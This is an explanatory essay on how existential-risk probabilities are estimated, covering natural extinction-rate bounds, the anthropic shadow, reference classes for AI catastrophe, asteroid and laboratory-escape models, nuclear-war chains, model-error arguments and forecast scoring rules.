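For hazards that have not changed, the long record is the right one to use. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used it to put an upper limit on the risk from all natural causes combined, including any nobody has thought of. If the rate of extinction from natural hazards is a constant $\mu$ per year, humanity's chance of surviving for $t$ years is $e^{-\mu t}$. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 per year, humanity would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the natural rate is almost certainly lower than that. The table gives the results for three lengths of record, converted to rates per century.

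| Record of survival | Rate that would give a 1 in 10 chance of lasting so long | Rate that would give a 1 in 1,000,000 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (modern human fossils from Ethiopia) | 1 in 87,000 per year (0.12% per century) | 1 in 14,000 per year (0.69% per century) |
| 315,000 years (older fossils from Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 per year (0.07% per century) | 1 in 23,000 per year (0.44% per century) |
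| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 per year (0.01% per century) | 1 in 140,000 per year (0.07% per century) |

These are upper limits, not estimates, and the true rate could be much lower. The middle column also does not mean there is a 10% chance that the risk is higher than the figure shown. To say that, we would need to know how likely each rate was before we looked at the record.

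Several other reference classes support the limits from the 200,000-year record. In the fossil record, at most about 1.8 mammal species per million have died out each year. Hominin species (humans and their extinct relatives) typically lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossils. Asteroids at least five kilometres wide hit the Earth about once every 6 million years, and mass extinctions have happened about once every 30 million years.

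Volcanoes are a harder case because, by one estimate, eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen every 17,000 years, more often than the limit of 1 in 87,000. But such eruptions need not threaten the whole species. Archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the most severe eruption of the past two million years, which took place 74,000 years ago.

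We still have to choose between these classes, but the choice matters much less than it did for Laplace's rule, because they all put the natural risk below 1% per century. Estimates for natural events are not always this consistent. Beard and colleagues describe how a researcher named Love compared two estimates of how often the Earth suffers a solar storm like the one in 1859, and could conclude only that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

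The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or become smaller. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude nuclear war, man-made climate change and engineered diseases, because our ancestors did not face them. Other hazards are partly natural, such as a natural disease that modern travel could spread much further than before, or a small asteroid impact that a government might mistake for a nuclear attack. The limits are still of some use for these hazards. Anyone who claims that a natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of wiping out humanity must believe that modern conditions have made such diseases at least 14 times more dangerous, or 870 times on the strictest limit. *Extinction of the human species* cites a related warning from the risk researcher Seth Baum that the limits leave out the fragility of modern civilisation.

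The record of survival puts a firm limit on natural risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also conclude that man-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but this comparison depends on unmodelled estimates. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction in 1962 was more than four times the highest limit in the table. However, Kennedy's odds were a personal judgement, and the figure of one in a thousand is an assumption.

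### Only survivors can look back

Any estimate based on humanity's record of survival may be flawed, because people who look back will always find that their ancestors survived, however dangerous the past was. If an asteroid had killed everyone 50,000 years ago, nobody would be here to make the estimate. Researchers call the catastrophes we could not have observed the anthropic shadow, and some think it makes the past look safer than it was.

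The effect would be greatest if intelligent species always needed exactly 200,000 years to develop science. Every species that studied its own past would then find that it had survived at least that long, so it could learn nothing about the risk from those 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because chance affects almost every biological and cultural change. In their main alternative, science has the same small chance of appearing in any year.

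The bias is then small. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1 in 1,000 per year and science takes a million years on average to appear. Nearly every species dies out before it develops science. The few that do develop it typically take only about 1,000 years, so they look back on a short record. A species that has survived for 200,000 years can therefore still conclude that the risk was low. Even if science is extremely unlikely to appear, the limit of 1 in 14,000 rises only to about 1 in 12,000, and the limit of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

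The bias becomes serious only if an early start to science is almost impossible. Against this, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This evidence is rather indirect, because people who make art and advanced tools may still be very far from being able to date fossils. The comparison with other mammals is more convincing, because scientists can study a species whether or not it survived, and the bias therefore hardly affects those records.

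Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues against the idea that the shadow biases estimates from the historical record. The case of a woman who has survived 20 rounds of what she believed was Russian roulette shows why somemight doubt the bias. She could never have observed her own death, but her chance of surviving with a loaded gun was $(5/6)^{20}$, or less than 3%, so she has good reason to suspect that the gun was empty. If humanity can reason about its past in the same way, our survival is ordinary evidence that the risk was low. Philosophers disagree about whether we can, because they disagree about whether our own existence counts as evidence.

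The problem is smaller for disasters that leave witnesses. If a nuclear war in 1962 had killed half of humanity, the other half would have known about it. The absence of such a war since 1945 is therefore evidence about how likely one is. To estimate the risk of extinction, we would also need to know what fraction of such wars would kill everybody, and no record contains that.

### Comparisons for AI

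The obvious record for AI is very short, so people have looked for more distant comparisons. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) gathers reference classes for the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) would cause human extinction by 2070. They give starting probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one chooses and combines them. Those extremes are about as far apart as the two answers from Laplace's rule. The averages run from about 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 25.

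The table shows four of the classes. Each contains several measurements, which Freitas-Groff combined in two ways, giving less weight to the ones that seemed less relevant.

| What the class measures | Lowest and highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of species that die out because a more capable species arises | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Chance that a threatening invention causes human extinction | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
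| Share of products with a serious defect | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Chance of human extinction from other alleged threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

Even within a single class, the estimate depends heavily on judgement. The comparison with other species includes the large animals that disappeared soon after humans arrived and projections for mammals in general. Nobody can say for certain which of these animals would be most like us if AI became more capable than people. The estimate also depends on the method of averaging. For this class, the arithmetic mean is about 13 times the geometric mean, because large values dominate the first and very small values pull down the second.

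The figures for inventions have a different weakness. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff had to start with an assumption about the rate, as Laplace did. Under the assumption in the exercise, a list of $n$ threatening but harmless inventions gives a chance of $0.5/(n+1)$ for the next one, or about 6% for a list of 7 and 0.6% for a list of 81. Laplace's assumption would nearly double both figures, and Freitas-Groff acknowledges that the choice matters a great deal. The result also depends on how many past inventions we think would have seemed threatening at the time, and on whether we count nuclear weapons, say, as one invention or several.

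Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering the other with the comparison it prefers. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a high or low estimate depends on. For example, someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 95% cannot base that figure on past inventions or asteroids. Even the highest figure for animals is 67%, so she needs a separate argument for why AI would be worse for us than we have been for other species. But the exercise does not lead to one well-supported number, and Freitas-Groff offers its results only as a starting point to be adjusted.

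Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, thinks people are too quick to call an event unique. His example is Grexit, the possible departure of Greece from the euro. In 2015 no country had ever left the currency, but forecasters could still compare Grexit with other failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, or forced changes of currency. Tetlock thinks even the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring belong to broader classes of events.

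Narayanan and Kapoor quote this example and accept that no event has a single correct reference class. They judge a comparison by how closely the process behind the new event resembles the process behind the old ones. Coin tosses resemble each other almost perfectly. Car accidents are similar enough that different sets of past data might change an estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Political crises are less alike, and extinction from AI, they argue, resembles past events far less than even the events Tetlock discusses do. They mention comparisons with extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but object that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

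This is a strong reply to the Grexit example. A failed debt negotiation involves governments, creditors and voters, as Grexit would have, so the causes are similar as well as the outcome. A bird that died out because people brought rats to its island has much less in common with humanity facing an AI system. But Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they write that we can learn nothing from the comparisons. People have introduced many dangerous technologies without dying out, which is a reason not to assume that the next one will kill everyone. It is a weak reason if the next technology is very different, and we cannot use it to determine whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

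### Narrowing the class or averaging several

Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest reference class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible advice for an insurer, which can narrow from all drivers to young drivers to young drivers in one city, and stop when the groups become too small. For human extinction, the narrower classes are more relevant but contain hardly any data. Species in general have a long record, *Homo sapiens* has a shorter one, and humans with nuclear weapons have only 81 years.

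We learn little from those 81 years when we treat them as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treated the 200,000. At a yearly risk of 2.8%, or 94% per century, humanity would have had a 1 in 10 chance of surviving since 1945, so the narrow record casts serious doubt only on higher risks. If that is too little data, we return to the long record and its 0.03% under Reichenbach's rule, but nearly all of that record predates the technologies that worry Ord.

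Averaging across classes avoids having to choose one, but we still have to choose weights. The result also depends on the type of average. The ordinary average of Laplace's two answers, 0.03% and 55%, is 27%, while their geometric mean is 1.4%. A forecaster who has made many similar predictions can check which weights worked best, but she has no such results for extinction.

It makes more sense to use each record for the hazards it fits. The long record can limit estimates of the risk from asteroids and volcanoes, and the period since 1945 can provide some evidence about nuclear war. Neither provides much evidence about AI or engineered pandemics, which account for most of Ord's total risk estimate.

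Someone who averages the two records anyway can reach almost any headline estimate by changing the weights. Putting 30% of the weight on the record since 1945 and 70% on the record of the whole species gives one in six, which is Ord's figure. Putting 2% on the recent record gives about 1%, MacAskill's figure. Neither Ord nor MacAskill used this method, and the two records give no basis for choosing the weights.

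## Would an explicit model make the number more trustworthy?

An average of two records with arbitrary weights deserves no more trust than a guess, even though it is calculated. A model deserves more trust if it describes how a catastrophe would happen and takes its inputs from observation. Asteroid impacts are the best example. The risk researcher Seth Baum told Open Philanthropy (2013), a grant-making organisation, that the asteroid risk is one of the few that researchers can quantify with confidence.

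### Asteroids

Astronomers estimate how often asteroids of different sizes hit the Earth by counting asteroids through telescopes and craters on the Earth and the Moon. Large asteroids are much rarer than small ones, and the numbers fall roughly as a power of the diameter. If $f(D)$ is the yearly rate of impacts by asteroids at least $D$ kilometres wide, then

$$f(D)=f(5)\left(\frac{5}{D}\right)^b.$$

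Asteroids at least five kilometres wide hit Earth about once every 6 million years. If we take $b=2$, a round number close to the measured values, those at least 10 kilometres wide hit about once every 24 million years and those at least 20 kilometres wide about once every 96 million.

To turn these rates into a risk of extinction, we need to know how large an asteroid would have to be to kill everyone. The risk per century is about 1 in 60,000 if the threshold is five kilometres, and about 1 in 960,000 if it is 20 kilometres, which is close to Ord's figure of one in a million. The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman gives the same figure in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, expressed as 1 in 100 million per year.

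Nobody has measured how large an asteroid would have to be to kill everyone. The one that ended the dinosaurs was about 10 kilometres wide, but many smaller animals survived it, and people can store food. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, writes that we also have no reliable way to estimate whether humanity would succeed in deflecting such an asteroid. So getting from the probability of an impact to the probability of extinction still takes judgement. But that judgement can't distort the estimate much, because extinction by asteroid can't be more likely than an impact. Someone who is certain that a five-kilometre asteroid would kill everyone, and that smaller ones would not, still gets only 1 in 60,000.

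Most hazards have no such ceiling. As titotal recounts, researchers listed over 13,000 terrorist attacks from a 50-year period and found that the number of deaths also followed a power law. Extending the curve to an attack that kills everyone gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this seriously. The data cover attacks that killed up to a few thousand people, and the curve has to continue for about seven more powers of ten. Over that range, raising the exponent by 0.5 makes the answer about 3,000 times smaller, and the measured exponent varied between 1.5 and 3 within the 50 years. Asteroids large enough to matter have hit the Earth before, so astronomers do not have to extrapolate nearly as far.

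### Laboratory escapes

People who share a model may still agree on very little, as a dispute about influenza research shows. In the early 2010s, virologists altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Critics feared that an altered virus would infect a laboratory worker and start a pandemic. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) estimated this risk by multiplying the chance that somebody in a laboratory becomes infected in a given year by the chance that the infection then spreads around the world.

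The first number comes from reports from American high-security laboratories, which recorded four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per year. The second, a range of 5% to 60%, comes from simple models of how influenza spreads. Multiplying them gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does this work.

Ron Fouchier, who ran such experiments at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He used the same two-number model and started from the same accident reports, but concluded that his laboratory would cause an infection that spread to others far less often than once every 33 billion years. Beard and colleagues cite the two estimates, which differ by more than seven orders of magnitude, as proof that a clear method need not be objective.

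The gap is a factor of about 40 million, and we can trace it to eight changes.

| Fouchier's change | Risk falls by a factor of | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Count only infections with viruses, of which the reports contain none, and treat this as fewer than one | 4 | Accident reports |
| Count 10 workers, where the average laboratory in the reports had 34 | 3.4 | Staff numbers |
| Allow for sealed cabinets, protective clothing, training and working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
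| Allow for vaccination | 2.9 | Studies of healthy adults |
| Allow for antiviral drugs after an accident | 5 | Clinical studies |
| Assume that a vaccinated and treated worker gives off less virus | 100 | Assumption, with some support from studies |
| Assume that quarantine cuts a worker's contacts from about 100 to one or none | 100 | Hospital policy |
| Assume that a virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well among people | 2 | Assumption, with some support from ferret experiments |

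Three round numbers, 10, 100 and 100, account for a factor of 100,000. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015, *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*) called the 10 and the quarantine factor arbitrary. They thought drugs and vaccination would make an infected worker only five to eight times less infectious, even if everything went well. They also said Fouchier had counted some protections twice, since many workers in the accident reports had already received vaccines and prompt treatment. Even with no virus infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the rate could still be up to about 3 in 2,044, or 0.15%, not far below the rate Lipsitch and Inglesby started with.

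Their best objection is that most of these protections work only if somebody notices the accident. Suppose one infected worker in ten doesn't realise there has been an accident. Nobody will quarantine that worker, so even if quarantine works perfectly in the other cases, it can reduce the overall risk by a factor of ten at most. In three accidents at American government laboratories in 2014, staff took dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they believed it was harmless, and the sealed cabinets there could not protect people in the laboratory that received it.

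Forecasters make this kind of mistake in other fields too. In 2015 Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, because he thought Trump had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each. According to titotal, Silver probably overlooked that a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next. Fouchier's safeguards are similarly linked, because an accident that gets past one unnoticed is likely to get past several.

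A figure of one escape in 33 billion years is very hard to believe, because diseases have escaped from laboratories before. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* lists a smallpox outbreak linked to a British university and three SARS outbreaks linked to laboratories in Asia in 2003 and 2004. Fouchier reasonably pointed out that his laboratory was safer than average and that he knew of no confirmed escape in over a century of influenza research.

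A larger study did narrow the range. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the chance of a pandemic from an accident in this research at 0.002% to 0.1% per year for the whole United States. The upper figure is 50 times the lower one. To estimate a worldwide risk that includes deliberate misuse, the paper multiplies both figures by eight. The factor of eight rests partly on the assumption that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States.

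### A chain of events leading to nuclear war

Hellman's model of nuclear war, in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (2012), has four steps: an event that could start a crisis over Cuba, the crisis itself, the first use of a nuclear weapon, and escalation to full-scale war. The yearly risk is the rate of the first step multiplied by the chance of each later step, given that the one before it has happened.

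Hellman counted three possible starting events in 50 years, or 6% per year. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) lists them as the deployment of American missiles in Turkey, a threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and a plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. He put the chance that such an event leads to a major crisis at 33%, and the chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%. His total of 0.02% to 0.5% per year implies that he also used about 10% to 50% for the last step. At a constant rate, that is 2% to 39% over a century.

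All of this 25-fold range comes from the last two steps. No crisis between nuclear powers has led to the use of a nuclear weapon, so Hellman had to rely on what happened in 1962 and on what people said about it. Beard and colleagues note that he openly chose this evidence to avoid seeming "alarmist".

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman puts the total at around 1% per year and explains how he would estimate steps that have not yet happened. His examples are judgements based on samples of two people. During the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and another officer talked him out of using it. Hellman considers about 25% a reasonable estimate of the chance that they would have fired it, since one of the two officers wanted to. In Kosovo in 1999, a British general refused an American general's order, fearing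 it would lead to fighting with Russian troops. One of the two generals was willing to take the risk, so Hellman suggests 50% as a first estimate of the chance that the British general would have agreed.

Hellman still prefers a reasonable model to "a guess or a gut-level reaction", and his argument from the Concorde crash of 2000 is a good one. The crash began when a tyre burst and damaged a fuel tank, which then caught fire. No Concorde had crashed before, but Concorde tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a tank. An engineer who had written down these steps would have seen the danger without knowing the exact probability of a crash. Hellman also thinks a very rough estimate is enough to tell a risk of 1% per year from one of 1 in 100 million.

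A model's result can still change quickly when the modeller's judgement does. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) compares the risk before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to one round of Russian roulette every 15 years, and the risk during the war to one round every year. With a six-chambered gun, that is a rise from about 1% to 17% per year.

Even a perfect estimate of the risk of nuclear war would leave out whether humanity recovers. Baum therefore writes the probability of an existential catastrophe from a given hazard as $P_1\times P_2$, where $P_1$ is the chance of the event and $P_2$ is the chance that the event, if it happens, is bad enough to be an existential catastrophe. Hellman estimates only $P_1$. If his 2% to 39% per century and Ord's one in a thousand for existential catastrophe from nuclear war are both right, $P_2$ is between about 0.25% and 5%, but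 neither of them has a record from which to calculate it.

### The chance that the model is wrong

Lipsitch and Inglesby ended their reply to Fouchier with a more general argument against very small probabilities. It comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. When a report says that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion, it gives the chance on the condition that its own argument is sound. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and let $A$ mean that the argument is sound. The probability we want is

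$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A).$$

Suppose the report looks very solid, and we give it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Suppose we also think a catastrophe unlikely even if it is flawed, and put that chance at one in a thousand too. Then

$$P(X)=10^{-9}\times 0.999+10^{-3}\times 10^{-3}\approx 10^{-6}.$$

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

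A flaw rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if they all examined papers as closely as the leading journals do. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong.

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. In the 19th century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity produces heat. The designers of an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the explosion reached 15 megatons instead of the four to eight they expected. Lipsitch and Inglesby made a calculation error in their 2014 paper. To estimate the deaths in a pandemic,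 they multiplied a world population of 7 billion by an infection rate of 24% to 38% and a death rate of 1% to 60%. They give the lowest result as 2 million, but it should be about 17 million. *Gain-of-Function Research*, a later ethical analysis, quotes a summary that repeats the 2 million figure.

Ord and colleagues apply their formula to particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One worry was that a collider at Brookhaven in the United States would create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert everything it touched. Physicists put the chance below 2 in a billion per year of operation, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a flaw in the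 argument. It relied on the survival of the Earth and the stars we can see, but did not account for the anthropic shadow.

Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the mistake and found that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, even lower than the original limit. A flawed argument can therefore have a true conclusion, which is why $P(X\mid\text{not }A)$ is so hard to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that we have "very little idea" what value to give it for the Large Hadron Collider, but they calculate how low it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and 6.5 billion people were alive at the time, the total risk would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it would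 be too bold to assume this without further argument.

That seems too demanding. A mistake in a safety argument does not create a danger, and someone who thought strange matter very unlikely before reading the argument can still think so after finding the mistake. Ord and colleagues themselves say we need not worry that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, because nobody can describe how it would happen. Physicists could describe how a collider might do it, but only by combining several unlikely hypotheses.

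The formula does show that nobody should take extremely small numbers at face value. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$ for a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. For a number that small, almost any doubt about the physics matters more than the number itself. Fouchier's estimate has the same weakness. If there is a 1% chance that he is wrong and the true risk is 0.01% per laboratory-year, the lowest figure from Lipsitch and Inglesby, the total is about one in a million per laboratory-year, more than 30,000 times his own upper figure. A 1% chance that Lipsitch and Inglesby are wrong, by contrast, would lower their estimate by at most 1%.

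Having several independent arguments can reduce the risk that a flaw in one makes the conclusion wrong. The safety study for the Large Hadron Collider argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate. It also argued that if they lasted and could swallow the Earth quickly, similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two independent arguments each had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million.

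### How much judgement is too much?

Defenders of headline estimates can cite the formula in their favour. If a careful calculation by physicists depends on a judgement about whether the physicists are right, then Ord's one in six differs from it only in how much it relies on judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point about the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. The essay argues that when people cannot avoid a choice, they have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities based on experts' qualitative assessments.

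Critics can draw the opposite conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor want an estimate to rest on past cases or a reliable theory, but neither past cases nor theory can supply $P(X\mid\text{not }A)$, the risk if the theory has failed. By their standard, the one in a million in the worked example is a guess, because nearly all of it comes from a made-up number. titotal is milder, and accepts that people will use made-up numbers but asks them to keep track of which ones are made up.

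Both sides overlook how much a good model can achieve without that missing number. Whatever value we choose for $P(X\mid\text{not }A)$, it cannot be more than 1, so

$$P(X)\le P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(\text{not }A).$$

In the worked example, the risk therefore cannot exceed about one in a thousand. We still have to judge how likely a flaw is, but retractions and known mistakes give us some evidence. Now suppose a model of AI gives a 10% risk of catastrophe, and we think there is a 50% chance that the model is flawed. The total risk could then be anything from 5% to 55%. The difference between physics and AI is very large, even if it may be one of degree, as defenders say.

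No model of AI risk yet deserves the trust people place in the physics of asteroids. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best method, although under European guidance, AI companies should already use the "state of the art". Engineers can list most of the ways a nuclear reactor might fail, but nobody can make a similar list for AI systems because they do many different things in many different settings. The paper also found that most research on catastrophic AI risk still describes scenarios without giving them probabilities.

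### Which methods are better?

Beard and colleagues counted how often their sources relied on opinion, and also rated ten methods of estimating existential risk. The table shows six of these methods. "Rigour" is how well a method uses the limited evidence, and "accessibility" is how easily a small research group can apply it.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
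|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Structured elicitation from experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |

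A fault tree starts from a disaster and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. If a disaster requires two safety systems to fail, and each fails 1% of the time, a fault tree that treats the failures as independent gives a chance of 1 in 10,000. But if one power cut in every 500 cases disables both systems, the true chance is at least 1 in 500. A Bayesian network can represent such shared causes, because it gives each event a separate probability for every combination of its causes. Somebody has to supply all those probabilities, however, and when data are scarce the result depends heavily on the modeller's starting assumptions. When Beard and colleagues wrote, nobody had used a Bayesian network to study existential risk directly.

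Structured elicitation uses no model of the hazard. In the Delphi technique, for example, experts answer questions separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The researcher David Manheim used a related approach with infectious disease specialists, who at first tended to deny that a natural disease could ever kill a billion people. He asked them to give a fundamental reason why it was impossible and to imagine what such a disease would be like. Only one still called it impossible, and that expert now gave the reason that public health measures would always stop such a disease in time.

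Beard and colleagues rate simple models slightly below one person's judgement for rigour, and organised judgement well above both. These ratings are informal opinions and can't settle the matter, but the laboratory dispute supports them. Lipsitch, Inglesby and Fouchier all used an explicit model but still disagreed by a factor of 40 million. The model did make it clear to each side which assumptions to challenge. Nobody can do the same with Ord's one-in-five chance that advanced AI agents would cause a catastrophe, because he doesn't break that estimate down into further numbers.

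In his reply, published by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Baum observed that the easiest methods to use tend to give the worst results, so better estimates will generally require more work. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted this trade-off but answered that the field could easily improve on both counts. Their original review supports this by describing several easy ways to make one person's judgement more rigorous. A forecaster can split a risk into separate threats and estimate each one, or state how far each piece of evidence moves the estimate. Neither requires a team or a computer model, but Beard and colleagues had not found a single study of existential risk that did either well.

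## Could any outcome show that such a forecast was wrong?

If forecasts of existential catastrophe had a track record, we could find out which methods work by comparing the forecasts with what happened. Cosmos Institute doubts that such a comparison could count against anyone. Suppose somebody gives AI a 30% chance of wiping out humanity. If humanity survives, she can point out that she gave survival a 70% chance. If AI does wipe out humanity, the outcome she gave 30% has happened, and there may be no one left to discuss her forecast.

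### One forecast and one outcome

The same is true of any single forecast that isn't close to 0% or 100%. A meteorologist who gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow can defend her forecast whether or not it rains. Even Graunt's figure was compatible with any one child living or dying, and people could use the parish records to correct it only because the records covered so many children.

A single outcome counts heavily against a forecast only if the forecast gave that outcome a very low probability. This idea is now called Cournot's principle, after Augustin Cournot, who wrote in 1843 that all of probability theory's predictive power comes from it. *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability* (2024) traces it back to Jacob Bernoulli in 1713 and says the mathematician Paul Lévy considered it the theory's only bridge to reality. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*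 (2018) describes a version in which an event of very small probability will not happen if somebody has singled it out in advance. Without that condition, the principle would rule out any ticket winning a lottery, since each one is very unlikely to win.

The principle also explains why we can test moderate forecasts in groups. If 1,000 independent events each have a 30% chance, it is extremely unlikely that fewer than 200 will happen. A forecaster who gave all of them 30% and saw only 150 happen was almost certainly wrong.

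An extreme forecast is therefore easier to discredit than a moderate one. If someone gives extinction a 99% chance by a fixed date and humanity is still here on that date, the forecast will look very wrong. Cosmos Institute reports Yudkowsky's figure as roughly 95% to 100%, and survival would count strongly against that figure if it had a deadline. Extinction would discredit a forecast of one in a million, though only in principle. Neither outcome would be strong evidence against a forecast of one in six.

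### A century without catastrophe

*The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) proposes a way to measure how strongly an outcome counts against a probability. A sceptic bets at the odds the probability implies, and the factor by which she multiplies her stake measures the evidence against it. That factor equals the outcome's probability on her view divided by its probability on the forecaster's. A factor of 5 might deserve attention, and one of 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive.

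Suppose a forecaster gives an existential catastrophe a one in six chance per century, and a sceptic thinks the chance is nearly zero. If a century passes safely, the factor in the sceptic's favour is

$$\frac{1}{5/6}=1.2.$$

Someone who began equally confident in both would now favour the sceptic by about 55% to 45%. At a constant rate, it would take about nine safe centuries for those odds to reach 5 to 1 and about 25 for them to reach 100 to 1.

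Survival since Ord published his estimate in 2020 has shifted the odds by only about 1%, and by less if most of the danger lies in future technologies. Survival helps even less in choosing between two low estimates, since a safe century shifts the odds between 1% and one in a million by a factor of only 1.01.

A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence than survival, favouring a one-in-six forecast over a one-in-a-million forecast by a factor of about 167,000. But if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to assess the forecasts. These calculations assume that survival counts as ordinary evidence, as Thomas argues it does.

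### Scoring many forecasts

Since one outcome reveals so little, people judge forecasters on many questions. Good calibration, where events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, is not enough. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

Scoring rules also reward forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. Let $p$ be the stated probability, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score, introduced in 1950, is $(p-y)^2$. A forecast of 20% scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so the same forecast scores $-\ln 0.2\approx 1.61$ if the event happens and $-\ln 0.8\approx 0.22$ if it doesn't.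 Lower is better for both scores.

Both rules are also proper, which means that a forecaster expects the best score if she reports her actual credence. If her credence is $q$ and she reports $p$, her expected Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $p=q$. Not every reasonable-looking rule has this property. If the penalty were simply the distance between $p$ and $y$, somebody with a credence of one in six would do best by reporting zero.

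Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. The choice can matter because two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently, no matter how many questions they answer.

### Two forecasters who differ only on unlikely events

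In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no scoring rule adequately penalises people who overstate tail risks, which are very unlikely events that would do great harm. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. In both sets the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that he reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million.

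F is the better forecaster, but her record would hardly show it. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to answer on the order of a hundred million questions for F to have a 95% chance of the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the same chance of the better Brier score. They conclude that a systematic overestimate of tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

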